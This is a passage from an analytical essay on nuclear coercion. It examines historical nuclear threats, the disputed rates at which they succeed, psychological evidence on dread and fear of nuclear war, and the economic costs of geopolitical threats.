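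The cause is also in some doubt. Hyun-Binn Cho, whose work Downes and Glaser discuss, points out that Romanian diplomats had told Beijing of Nixon's interest in better relations, and that Chinese analysts thought resuming the border talks would help bring the Americans closer. But the Chinese notes of the main meeting with the Romanians don't mention Nixon's message, and Cho accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect. The case for compellence looks good here, and better than for any other nuclear threat of the period outside Cuba.

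It is less clear that China was ever in much danger of a deliberate strike. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet weapons were aimed at Chinese nuclear sites, but that nobody in Moscow was visibly preparing for war. Perkovich takes the article as a hint that the threat's purpose was diplomatic. He quotes the historian Michael Gerson, who found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously contemplated a nuclear attack. If they never did, China's estimate of *p* was far too high, but it was enough to make China negotiate.

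### The other threats on the list

The table below lists all ten of Downes and Glaser's cases. They count the threats to Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in August 1969 as successes.

| Threat | Demand | What the target gave up |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Japan, 1945 | Surrender unconditionally | Surrendered, after two atomic bombings and a Soviet invasion |
| Soviet Union to Britain and France, 1956 | Withdraw from the Suez Canal | Withdrew, mainly under American economic pressure |
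| Soviet Union to the United States, Britain and France, 1958 | Leave West Berlin | Nothing |
| Soviet Union to the same three, 1961 | Leave West Berlin | Nothing |
| United States to Soviet Union, 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Removed them, in exchange for American concessions |
| Soviet Union to China, June 1969 | Resume border talks | Nothing |
| Soviet Union to China, August 1969 | Resume border talks | Resumed talks but gave no ground in them |
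| United States to Soviet Union and North Vietnam, October 1969 | End the Vietnam War | Nothing |
| United States to Egypt, 1973 | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Dropped it, very probably for other reasons |
| India to Pakistan, 2001–02 | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism and hand over twenty suspects | Made promises and soon went back on them |

Several of these threats failed for mundane reasons. During the Suez crisis, the Soviet leader Nikolai Bulganin wrote to the British prime minister, asking how Britain would fare if stronger states attacked it with "rocket weapons". The Soviets could not yet carry out such an attack, and the British government thought the letter was a bluff. Over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev kept extending his own deadlines and finally cancelled them. India sent 800,000 troops to the Pakistani border and left them there for months, which made an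 invasion look less and less likely.

Nixon's threat over Vietnam was so badly arranged that no one could have obeyed it. He wrote to Ho Chi Minh warning of "measures of great consequence and force" unless there was a breakthrough by 1 November 1969. When Ho rejected this, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for over two weeks, hoping to frighten Moscow into putting pressure on Hanoi. But to hide the alert from the American public, he kept it so small that it looked like a bluff. He also didn't connect it clearly with Vietnam, so the Soviets had to guess its purpose. In 1973 the United States sent Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, an even vaguer message, asking him only to consider what would happen to his country if two nuclear powers confronted each other there. According to one second-hand account, he dismissed the accompanying American alert as "cheap blackmail".

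Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Brinkmanship Busts*, also describe leaders, among them Khrushchev and Nixon, who openly brandished nuclear weapons but failed to get their way. Such cases are as much evidence of how well governments communicate as of how greatly their targets feared nuclear war. A better-run threat might have obtained more, but an alert frightening enough to work would also have been more dangerous.

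### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats, which Perkovich narrows to one. For each statement, he asks whether it came from a leader who can order a launch, whether it contains a clear demand, whether the state has suffered the kind of losses it says would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and whether its leader has to act at once. He considers military moves more serious if they are secret, rare and hard to detect, if they involve the nuclear weapons themselves, and if they look more like preparations for an attack than efforts to protect the weapons.

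A government that wants to coerce an opponent needs its preparations to be noticed, but it would have good reason to hide them if it meant to attack. The moves that are most useful for frightening an opponent are therefore often weak evidence that an attack is coming.

On 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that its deterrent forces were on high alert. Perkovich classifies this as an allusion with a gesture. In nearly every such episode, American, British, French or NATO officials said they had detected no preparations to use nuclear weapons. In September 2022, however, as Ukrainian troops were routing the Russians in Kharkiv and Kherson, Vladimir Putin promised to defend Russia's territory with "all weapon systems available to us" and added that this was not a bluff. The Americans also intercepted Russian military leaders' discussions of nuclear use. Perkovich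 has heard vague reports of signs that Russia may have been readying some of its shorter-range weapons, but governments have not published the details.

Even this threat doesn't seem to have stopped the Ukrainians, who took back the city of Kherson in November. Putin had already retreated in public on 27 October, when he denied any need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine and claimed that Russia had only hinted at them in reply to Western leaders. On 16 November, G20 leaders meeting in Bali declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

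Russia may have obtained more from Ukraine's supporters. Some commentators complain that its threats frightened Western governments out of giving Ukraine the help it needed to win. If they are right, withholding weapons was a concession that harmed Ukraine, even though the threats were partly addressed to other countries. But it is hard to establish how much was withheld and why. Even without Putin's threats, Russia's nuclear arsenal gave NATO governments strong reasons to avoid fighting it directly. Perkovich judges how serious threats were from the sender's side and leaves their effects on the target to others, so we can't infer a success rate from his count of one.

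More recently, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, after its expiry in February 2026. Perkovich suggests that this could be a "relieving" manipulation, one that seeks political advantage by making people less afraid. He also examined the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, after which President Trump said he had stopped a nuclear conflict. Indian and Pakistani analysts concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or believed that the other had.

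### Why the success rates disagree

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) tested whether nuclear weapons help compellent threats succeed, using more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book uses 210. Nina Tannenwald reports in Trager and colleagues' roundtable that states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for states without them. When nuclear states threatened targets that had no nuclear weapons, they succeeded 16 percent of the time.

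The sample is too small to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Only fifty of the threats came from nuclear-armed states, so 20 percent means ten successes. If nuclear weapons made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance roughly one time in ten. Kyle Beardsley, another of the reviewers, adds that failing to find an advantage does not prove that none exists. The 2013 paper makes the more careful claim that threats from nuclear states are "no more likely to succeed".

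Also, only six of those fifty threats were nuclear by Downes and Glaser's definition. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, lists failed American demands against Panama in 1989, Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, among others, and nobody seriously expected a nuclear strike over any of them. The 20 percent therefore measures how often states with nuclear weapons get their way when they threaten force of any kind.

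Sechser and Fuhrmann know this and think it is the right test of the common belief that nuclear weapons loom behind everything their owners do. Robert Trager, who introduces the roundtable, compares a nuclear state to a traffic officer. She probably carries a gun, but that isn't why drivers obey her. Sechser and Fuhrmann give several reasons for the poor record. A strong state can usually get what it wants with conventional forces. Using nuclear weapons would bring sanctions, hostile alliances and a general outcry. And most compellent demands concern things the coercer has lived without for years, so the target doubts that the coercer would start a nuclear war to get them.

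Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined 19 crises in which leaders brandished their nuclear arsenals. Their book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, groups these into nine failures and ten cases in which the threat seemed to work. Petrucelli's review reports success in 10 of 19, a better rate than for compellent threats in general. But Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that even these ten are weak examples of nuclear coercion, and Petrucelli notes that a good number could count as successful deterrence instead. According to Downes and Glaser, removing the cases that were deterrent or lacked a nuclear demand leaves about half a dozen. Most of these failed, with Cuba and the Soviet threat to China as the exceptions.

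The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found nuclear weapons more useful for coercion than Sechser and Fuhrmann did. He looked at 52 pairings of opponents in crises where both had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with the larger arsenal usually came out ahead. *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares the two studies and suggests that both could be right, because nuclear weapons may be poor tools of coercion in general and still give the stronger side an edge in the few crises where nuclear war is a real possibility.

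But Kroenig counted victories in crises, and a state can win a crisis without compelling anyone. If a rival demands West Berlin and the United States keeps it, the United States has won by deterrence. Downes and Glaser find nuclear compellent threats in only 17 percent of his pairings. His result is evidence that larger arsenals go with better outcomes, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone handed over something because of a threat.

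#### Coding

Downes and Glaser's own rate of 30 percent is three successes out of ten, so small changes in the coding alter it a lot. They admit that the 1969 threat over Vietnam and the 1973 threat to Egypt barely qualify. Without those two, the rate is three out of eight, or 38 percent. If we keep them but agree with Sechser and Fuhrmann that the Soviet Union got nothing of value from China, the rate falls to two out of ten, or 20 percent. If we also leave out Japan, on the grounds that the United States was already dropping the bombs, it falls to one out of nine, or 11 percent.

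Experts also disagree about whether some of the threats happened. Downes and Glaser include India's pressure on Pakistan in 2001–02 because India moved nuclear-capable missiles and tested another during the crisis, although its spoken nuclear threats were meant to deter. Perkovich holds that neither country's leaders made a credible nuclear threat in that crisis or in any since. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984, but Richard Betts, using his looser definition, counted American threats in 1973 and 1980.

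It can even be unclear who was threatening whom. In the Cuban crisis, the United States is usually considered the coercer because it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. Beardsley suggests starting the account before the missiles arrived. The Soviet Union then looks like a coercer that obtained a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

#### Selection

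Weaker or less committed targets tend to give way early, so those that still resist when a nuclear threat comes are unusually stubborn. A low success rate against them doesn't show that a nuclear threat would fail against an average government. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that the existing debate is misleading because it neglects this selection effect.

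Surprise threats are different because the target has had no chance to back down beforehand. Japan didn't know that the atomic bomb existed, and Khrushchev had expected to get his missiles into Cuba before the Americans noticed. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help the coercer in such cases, and two of their three successes, Japan and Cuba, fit. Of the other surprise threats, the one over Suez convinced no one and the one against Egypt was too vague to matter. Four cases are too few to confirm the theory, especially since it was partly built to explain them.

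Beardsley objects that a state with more power may demand more, as the coercer in the earlier arithmetic would when *pD* rises. Its success rate could then stay flat while it wins bigger concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear states do not generally make larger demands than other states, and that they had no advantage in either low-stakes or high-stakes disputes. Beardsley also wonders whether states that are bad at coercion are the ones that build nuclear weapons, which would hide any benefit the weapons bring. Sechser and Fuhrmann concede that this needs more research.

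#### Unspoken threats

A government might also give way before anyone threatens it. There would then be no threat to record, and the concession might pass for ordinary diplomacy. The American strategist Paul Nitze thought in the 1950s that the possibility of using atomic weapons would affect every future war. If he was right, studies of explicit threats could miss most of what governments obtain through nuclear weapons.

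Downes and Glaser doubt that states have made concessions on any scale in anticipation of nuclear threats. A target that sees a threat coming can usually wait and still concede in time, and the threat may never come. They also reason that no one would expect a nuclear threat over a minor matter, so any concessions made in advance would have to be large and historians would have noticed them, but they know of none. The best candidate they discuss is Washington's decision to recognise Communist China and downgrade relations with Taiwan after China acquired nuclear weapons. But the United States also wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, and there is no direct evidence that the Chinese bomb affected the decision.

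Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for hidden successes in disputes already under way when one side acquired nuclear weapons. If opponents quietly gave in to the new nuclear power, the concessions should appear in the record of the dispute. They say this and their other tests weaken the case for hidden successes but do not rule them out. Small concessions, such as a softer embassy note or a protest that a nervous government decides not to make, remain the hardest to exclude.

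### What the targets gave up

Apart from Japan, the concessions that historians can plausibly trace to nuclear threats are small compared with the damage threatened. China resumed talks, and the Soviet Union removed missiles that had been in Cuba for only weeks and got something in return. No state has handed over a province or changed its government because of a nuclear threat that was not carried out.

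The rule that a target complies when *c* is less than *pD* helps explain this. When *D* is the destruction of a country, even a tiny *p* should justify a substantial concession, yet the Western powers stayed in Berlin and Pakistan gave India little more than promises. They may have thought the chance of a deliberate attack was close to zero, or feared that giving in would invite further demands. They also had nuclear weapons or allies who did, so the coercer risked retaliation. Targets gave up most when the demand was modest and they had come to believe an attack might be coming, as in 1969.

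The known concessions are a minimum, because they leave out most of what deterrence may have obtained. If American threats kept China from invading Quemoy, or Russian threats kept Western weapons out of Ukraine, the losses to the threatened governments could be considerable. The evidence for these losses is poor because they consist of things that governments didn't do.

A threat can fail completely and still do harm, because its target may decide never to be in that position again. In the roundtable with Trager and colleagues, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that China, North Korea and other countries sought the bomb mostly because they feared nuclear blackmail, not because they wanted to blackmail anyone themselves. As evidence, they note that China did not begin a campaign of nuclear demands after its first test in 1964. Ellsberg similarly thinks that repeated American threats helped to bring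 down Khrushchev, who had relied on bluffs, and that his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, then promised the Soviet military whatever it would take to catch up.

Threats are unlikely to be the whole explanation in either case. China was a large country with powerful enemies and hoped to recover Taiwan, so it might have built a bomb without any threats. But if American threats even hastened the decision, they harmed the United States by helping to create another nuclear-armed rival, whether or not they ever won a concession from Beijing. The consequences reached other countries too. In August 1969, Soviet diplomats talked of attacking the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nor, a product of the programme that Mao had started under American pressure in 1955.

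## Fear and waiting as injuries

A threat that wins no concession and sets off no arms race can still make people miserable while they wait to see what happens. Psychologists attribute this to dread of a future harm, uncertainty about whether it will come, and lack of control over it. They study these reactions in the laboratory with harms mild enough for volunteers to accept, usually electric shocks.

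### Waiting and not knowing

Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread*, scanned volunteers' brains while they waited for shocks to the foot, and let them choose between shocks of different strengths after different delays. Many preferred to get the shock over with, which they would have no reason to do if they cared only about the pain itself. Almost a third, whom Berns called "extreme dreaders", would take a stronger shock to avoid a longer wait. While waiting, they showed more activity than the others in pain-processing regions of the brain that involve attention. Berns suggested that they concentrated so hard on the coming shock that waiting for it was as unpleasant as the shock itself.

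The extreme dreaders accepted extra voltage to shorten the wait, which breaks the earlier rule that a target won't knowingly concede more than *D*. Suppose waiting in fear does a target harm *w*, and complying ends the wait at once. Refusing then brings an expected harm of *pD* + *w*, and she will concede up to that amount. With *D* = 100, *p* = 0.2 and *w* = 5, her limit rises from 20 to 25. If she is certain that the harm is coming, her limit is 105, which is more than *D*. But the waits were brief and the shocks bearable, so we shouldn't assume that governments would do the same.

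Most of the volunteers in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, 26 out of 33, preferred to have the same pain sooner and would accept more pain to bring it forward. Longer delays made them keener to get it over with, but only up to a point. The best-fitting model adds up all the dread still to come, with dread growing exponentially as the pain approaches. Suppose dread is 8 units on the last day, 4 on the day before, 2 on the day before that, and so on. A week's notice then causes almost 16 units in total, and a year's notice hardly any more.

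A threat with a deadline fits this model quite well. But people living within range of a rival's missiles face no deadline, so there is no last day when their dread would peak. The experiment can't show whether they get used to the threat or feel a little dread for decades.

For *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues had 45 people each play 320 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, players saw a picture of one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they got a painful shock on the hand, even if they had guessed correctly. The chance of a snake under each rock changed about every 30 rounds, so players had to keep revising their estimates. They rated their stress every few rounds, and the researchers measured pupil size and sweating, though not every player's recordings were usable.

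Stress tracked what the researchers call irreducible uncertainty, which remains even when someone knows the odds, as with a coin toss. If *p* is the player's estimate of the chance of a shock, this uncertainty is

*p*(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when a shock is as likely as not. It falls to 0.09 when the chance of a shock is 10 or 90 percent, and to zero when the shock is certain. Players reported the most stress when the chance was near 50 percent, and their pupil and skin responses followed the same pattern. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, similarly found higher anxiety after a signal that preceded a shock half the time than after one that always did.

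Fear therefore doesn't rise in step with expected harm. Moving *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles *pD*, but on this evidence it should reduce the part of the stress that comes from not knowing. That part was also fairly small. The players' stress depended on how stressed they already were and how many shocks they had recently received, and the people in the dread experiments suffered over shocks they knew were coming. More importantly for nuclear threats, every snake brought the same sort of shock, so the experiment varied *p* but not *D*. It doesn't show how people respond to a very small chance of enormous harm.

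The findings suggest why vague threats can be cruel. Ellsberg and Schelling recommended uncertainty to coercers because it makes ruinous threats believable, but it also seems to make the wait harder to bear. However, players whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely were also better at guessing where the snakes were, which de Berker and colleagues take as a sign that stress helps people learn in dangerous surroundings. A person who cannot act on what she learns would not get this benefit.

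### Threats in captivity

In older experiments that de Berker and colleagues cite, rats that could predict or control the timing of their shocks showed weaker stress responses than rats that couldn't. The best evidence in humans comes from people whose captors had taken away nearly all their control, and it includes the closest comparison anyone has made between threats and the acts threatened.

Başoğlu, Livanou and Crnobarić (2007), in *Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment*, surveyed 279 torture survivors from Sarajevo, Banja Luka, Rijeka and Belgrade. Most were men, many of them former soldiers, who had been prisoners in the wars that broke up Yugoslavia. They had last been tortured an average of eight years earlier. Interviewers asked about 46 kinds of ill-treatment, and the survivors rated each one they had suffered for how distressing it was, from 0 (not at all) to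 4 (extremely), and how helpless they felt, from 0 (completely in control) to 4 (entirely helpless). The table gives the average ratings for the threats and for some of the acts.

| Treatment | Survivors who reported it | Distress | Helplessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 16 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Suffocation | 27 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Electric torture | 23 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Sham execution | 86 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Threats of rape | 43 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
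| Beating | 245 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Threats against family | 143 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Threats of death | 252 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Threats of further torture | 211 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Pulling, dragging or lifting by the hair | 164 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Survivors rated a sham execution as badly as electric torture and worse than a beating. Threats of death came out slightly below beatings.

Only one pair of rows compares a threat with the same act carried out. The threat of rape scores 3.6 and rape scores 3.9. The gap is small, but the scale stops at 4, so someone who rates a threat "extremely distressing" can't rate the act any higher, even if she found it ten times worse. Başoğlu and colleagues defend the scale on the grounds that survivors gave lower ratings to other things, such as hunger and lack of privacy. This shows that the scale can separate bad experiences from very bad ones, but not that it can distinguish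 among the worst.

The table has ratings for sham executions and threats of death but not for being killed, because the ratings come from survivors. They show that being threatened with death can be about as distressing as being beaten, but it doesn't follow that the threat is nearly as bad as death.

The researchers also looked for lasting illness, mainly post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They left out 49 people whose worst memory was of some other event in the war. Among the remaining 230 people, 45 percent of the 20 who had suffered no physical torture had PTSD at the time of the interview, as did 43 percent of the 44 whose only physical torture was beating and 60 percent of the 166 who had suffered other kinds.

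These differences could easily be due to chance. With age, sex, education and the survivors' own ratings taken into account, each step up this scale of physical torture multiplied the odds of PTSD by 1.41, but the margin of error ran from 0.89 to 2.25. (The odds are the number of people with a disorder divided by the number without it.) The data are therefore compatible with physical torture making no difference, and also with each step doubling the odds. Helplessness was a more reliable predictor of PTSD. Each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.70, with a margin of error that excluded no effect.

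Başoğlu and colleagues conclude that loss of control and distress cause the lasting damage, whether or not the captors inflict pain. The group's earlier study of political activists gives this some support. The activists had endured an average of 23 forms of torture, but they had prepared themselves for it, and two-thirds never developed PTSD. The survivors rated their own helplessness years afterwards, and those who still have nightmares may remember feeling more helpless than others do. The researchers think this is unlikely to have affected the results much, because they based the ratings on detailed accounts of what each person had done to cope.

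The more serious difficulty is that the 20 people who were not physically tortured had suffered far more than threats. They reported almost twelve kinds of ill-treatment each, from a list that included isolation, hunger, humiliation and watching others suffer. The study is good evidence that captors can do lasting damage without inflicting severe pain, but it doesn't show how much of that damage came from threats.

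A captive also differs from a citizen who hears about a nuclear threat on the news. His captors are in the room talking about him, and he has probably seen or felt what they do to prisoners. He can't leave, and they decide when he sleeps and eats. The citizen shares the threat with millions of people, has never seen it carried out, and can turn off the news and go to work. She may be as powerless to prevent a nuclear war as he is to prevent a beating, but she still controls nearly everything else in her life. It would be a mistake to apply ratings like 3.3 or 3.7 from the camps to a whole population.

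### Fear of nuclear war

During the Cold War, researchers studying nuclear fear mostly questioned young people. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (Riad, Drobov and colleagues, 2023) reviews some of the results. In 1975, 7.5 percent of American high-school seniors in a national survey said they often worried about nuclear war, and by 1980 the share had roughly quadrupled. In a 1982 study of more than 900 Americans aged 12 to 19, 32 percent were very worried about nuclear war, compared with 18 percent about leaks from nuclear power stations. Young American adults questioned repeatedly during the 1980s became steadily more anxious.

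These figures show that many people worried, but they are little evidence of how much the worry hurt them. Some psychologists argued that worrying about nuclear war was associated with good mental health. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish teenagers for five years to find out what became of the worriers. The teenagers filled in the first questionnaire in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991. More than a quarter of the girls and about one in seven of the boys said they feared nuclear war at least once a week.

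By 1995, 42 percent of those frequent worriers had symptoms that pointed to a common mental disorder such as depression or anxiety, compared with 24 percent of those who had reported no fear of nuclear war. The frequent worriers' odds of a disorder were still about twice as high after adjustment for general anxiety and immature ways of coping. People who worried less often did not have a clearly higher risk.

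Researchers lost interest in how people respond to nuclear weapons as the Cold War ended. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* reports on a 2026 review that found only 256 empirical papers on the subject since the 1980s, with very few from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Riad and colleagues had to adapt their questions from Cold War surveys.

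The 591 respondents were students at Czech universities, surveyed in March and April 2022. About 42 percent agreed that they often felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war, and 46 percent thought the chances of one in their lifetime were very high. Students who felt depressed about nuclear war also had more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.38) and of depression (0.27), where 1 would be a perfect match. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, so the percentages may not hold for Czech students in general, and are even less likely to hold for the whole country.

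*Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) had a better sample, 3,091 adults matched to the German population by age, sex and region. In the third week of March 2022, people with probable anxiety disorders rated their fear of nuclear war at 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, and everyone else rated it at 2.3. The difference is medium-sized, about half a standard deviation, and the gap for depression was smaller, about 0.3. Each extra point of nuclear fear was associated with 1.54 times the odds of probable anxiety and 1.22 times the odds of probable depression, after adjustment for health, habits and social background.

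Fear of a conventional war gave nearly the same results. Most people who feared one kind of war feared the other, so Hajek and colleagues couldn't separate the two fears. Some of what was recorded as nuclear anxiety in 2022 was probably anxiety about the war in general.

### Did the worry cause the illness?

We know from laboratory experiments that anticipation causes distress, because the experimenters decide who expects a shock and when. Researchers cannot decide who fears nuclear war. Hajek and colleagues accept that anxiety or depression may make people more afraid of war, rather than the reverse. Riad gives a similar warning about his own study, because he and his colleagues questioned each student only once.

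The Finnish study is stronger evidence because the fear came before the disorder. But the teenagers' general tendency to be anxious predicted later disorder far more strongly than nuclear fear did. Those with the highest anxiety scores had about four and a half times the odds of later disorder of those with the lowest. Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for this tendency and excluded teenagers who had already used mental health services. They could not rule out that some other vulnerability produced both the early fear and the later illness, and they leave open whether the fear was a cause or only a sign.

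Another approach is to check whether mental health got worse when the danger grew. *Psychological well-being in Europe after the outbreak of war in Ukraine* (Scharbert, Humberg and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a study that happened to be under way in the weeks around the invasion, in which 1,341 people in 17 European countries reported their mood up to four times a day. Average well-being didn't measurably change in the month before the invasion, while Russian troops were massing on the border. On the day of the invasion it fell by 0.20 on a standardised scale, a small drop for the average person. It then recovered over roughly two months, though the estimate of the recovery is imprecise.

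The threat of an invasion did no detectable harm to this distant public, but the invasion itself did some. The participants may not have believed that Russia would attack, in which case the threat was unlikely to frighten them. The invasion also made a wider war more likely, so people who felt worse on 24 February may have been reacting partly to a new threat to themselves and not only out of sympathy for Ukraine. Well-being was lower on days when people posted more about Ukraine on Twitter, which fits either explanation.

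Changes in rates of illness give a rough upper limit on how many people fear made ill. Hajek and colleagues found probable depression in 23.1 percent of German adults in March 2022 and probable anxiety in 16.0 percent. A survey using the same questionnaires in August and September 2021 had found 20.0 and 13.4 percent. If fear of war caused the whole increase, it pushed about three adults in a hundred over the threshold for probable depression. The pandemic, the season and differences between the samples could account for some or all of the increase. Any effect may have lasted, though. *DigiHero*, a German study of more than 19,400 people summarised in *Compounded Effects of Multiple Global Crises on Mental Health*, found raised anxiety and depression in the weeks after the invasion, and symptoms were still clinically significant six months later.

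In a country with 50 million adults, three in a hundred would still be 1.5 million people, but a war that killed even a fraction of those 50 million would be far worse. The evidence supports the modest claim that nuclear threats cause widespread distress, mostly mild and temporary, and may make some vulnerable people ill.

### Unnoticed dangers and empty threats

All of this harm depends on people knowing about the threat. If Nixon's hidden alert of October 1969 raised the risk of an accident, Americans were in more danger that month without being more frightened, and a survey of their mental health would not have detected the added danger. Babies and people who don't follow the news can likewise be endangered by a threat without fearing it.

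Keeping a danger secret doesn't always spare people fear. The University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children’s Nuclear Anxiety* describes research published in 2026 in which researchers argue that adults' silence can make children more anxious, because they are left to interpret frightening pictures of nuclear explosions alone. But these children had already seen the pictures, and people don't fear a danger they know nothing about, however serious it is.

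People can also be terrified when they are in no danger. The 86 survivors of sham executions rated them 3.7 out of 4 on average, although the executioners never meant to kill them. In 2018 the authorities in Hawaii sent out a false missile warning, and people had good reason to be afraid while they believed it. Fear harms people while they feel it, and learning that the danger wasn't real ends the fear but doesn't undo the harm.

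So fear is a poor guide to danger, and frequent news coverage can make people more afraid without putting them in more danger. In the Czech survey, 57 percent of students who checked the war news every couple of hours felt depressed about nuclear war, compared with 27 percent of those who avoided it, although both groups lived in the same country and faced the same chance of being hit. Worried people may check the news more often, so the coverage may not have caused the difference.

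## What people spend and forgo because of a threat

Frightened people also change what they do. The passer-by who takes taxis for a year after the robbery spends money to avoid a danger that may never return. Firms and governments do the same on a larger scale when they postpone factories, avoid risky trading partners, buy insurance and build weapons. Researchers can measure these precaution costs more easily than fear, because much of what people spend or forgo shows up in economic statistics.

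### Why firms wait and savers may not save

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build a factory for 100. The factory will bring in 130 if there is peace, but a war within the year would make it worthless. The firm puts the chance of war at 20 percent, so its expected profit from building now is 0.8 × 130 − 100, or 4. If it waits a year to see whether war comes, it gives up 5 in sales if there is peace, but still makes 25. If there is war, it doesn't build and loses nothing. Its expected profit from waiting is therefore 0.8 × 25, or 20, so it waits, even though building now would be profitable on average. With these figures, the firm would wait at any chance of war above about 5 percent.

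Waiting has what economists call option value, because the firm can't get its money back once it has built the factory. If peace holds, the firm has still lost 5 because the threat led it to build a year late.

Other precautions make the harm itself less likely. If spending *k* lowers the probability of losing *D* from *p* to *q*, it is worth doing when

*k* < (*p* − *q*)*D*

A target who can protect herself for less than a coercer demands will do so instead of conceding. If a bodyguard would keep her completely safe for 8, no robber can get more than 8 from her, however terrible his threat.

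The threat of war can lead people to save more or to save less. Someone who fears losing her job because of a war has a reason to put money aside, but someone who expects the war to kill her or destroy her savings might as well spend the money.

### Threats and acts in the American economy

Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, tried to separate the economic effects of threats from those of violence. The two Federal Reserve economists searched articles published since 1985 in ten American, British and Canadian newspapers for combinations of words that suggest international danger, such as "war" within two words of "risk". Five groups of searches covered threats of war, threats to peace, military build-ups, nuclear threats and terrorist threats. Three others covered acts, meaning the start of a war, its escalation, or a terrorist attack. They used the share of matching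 articles to build one monthly index for threats and another for acts.

The indices measure newspaper coverage, which does not always match the level of danger. The nuclear searches peaked in August 1963, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, rather than during the Cuban missile crisis ten months earlier. The threats index also counts articles about fears and concerns, so it covers warnings and hazards as well as coercive threats.

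Caldara and Iacoviello put the indices into a statistical model of the US economy, using quarterly data from 1986 to 2019 on investment, hours worked, share prices, market volatility, oil, interest rates and credit conditions. The model predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. It treats any movement in an index that it did not predict as a surprise, and estimates what usually happens to the economy afterwards. To interpret these estimates as cause and effect, they have to assume that the American economy doesn't set off international crises within the same quarter. They support this assumption by showing that economic and financial news does not help predict the combined index.

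After a large surprise in the combined index, business investment falls by 1.5 percent within about a year and hours worked by 0.6 percent. Isolating the effect of threats is harder, because an attack usually makes people fear another one. In the model, a jump in both indices at once counts as a surprise in acts, so a rise in threats counts as a threat surprise only if acts do not immediately rise too.

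Unexpected increases in threats and in acts reduced investment and hours worked by similar amounts, though the effects of acts lasted longer. Caldara and Iacoviello then repeated the analysis with one index held constant. Threats still reduced investment and hours when acts did not change. Acts did less damage when threats were held constant, so part of the harm from wars and attacks seems to come from fear of what will happen next.

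The model doesn't show that threatening a war costs as much as fighting one. It compares an unusually large rise in newspaper coverage of threats with an unusually large rise in coverage of violence, which need not be the violence that was threatened. Caldara and Iacoviello also stress that, apart from the attacks of September 2001, most of the events in their data did not directly hit the United States, and that countries with wars on their own soil suffer very large drops in economic activity.

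Their data for 26 countries from 1900 to 2019 give some idea of the difference, although here they did not separate threats from acts. When coverage of danger involving a country increased by one standard deviation, the chance of an economic disaster beginning there that year rose from about 2 percent to 9 percent. Growth the following year was about a third of a percentage point lower on average, but the worst tenth of outcomes worsened by four times as much. The average understates the danger because most years of danger end without disaster.

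In drafts from 2017 and 2019, Caldara and Iacoviello blamed threats for most of the damage. The December 2019 draft (Caldara and Iacoviello 2019) reported that a large unexpected rise in threats predicted a 1.6 percent fall in investment over the next year, while one in acts of war or terrorism predicted almost no change. They had searched for acts with a short list of phrases such as "terrorist act" and "outbreak of the war". In the published version, they also count articles about armies attacking, invading or shelling, and they blame both threats and acts. The older searches may have missed so much violence that its effect was hard to detect. Threats reduce investment in both versions, but the finding that distant wars hardly matter does not hold under the new method.

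### What investors charge for a threat

More recently, Gonçalves, Melone and Ricciardi (2025) again found a bigger role for threats than for acts in *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, which uses a longer-running version of the same indices. In American data since 1947, investment was about 4 percent lower in the quarter after a one-standard-deviation rise in threats, controlling for acts. Investment did not fall after a rise in acts. This comparison is simpler than the Federal Reserve model. It includes a time trend but does not control for interest rates or share prices, so other causes could explain some of the 4 percent.

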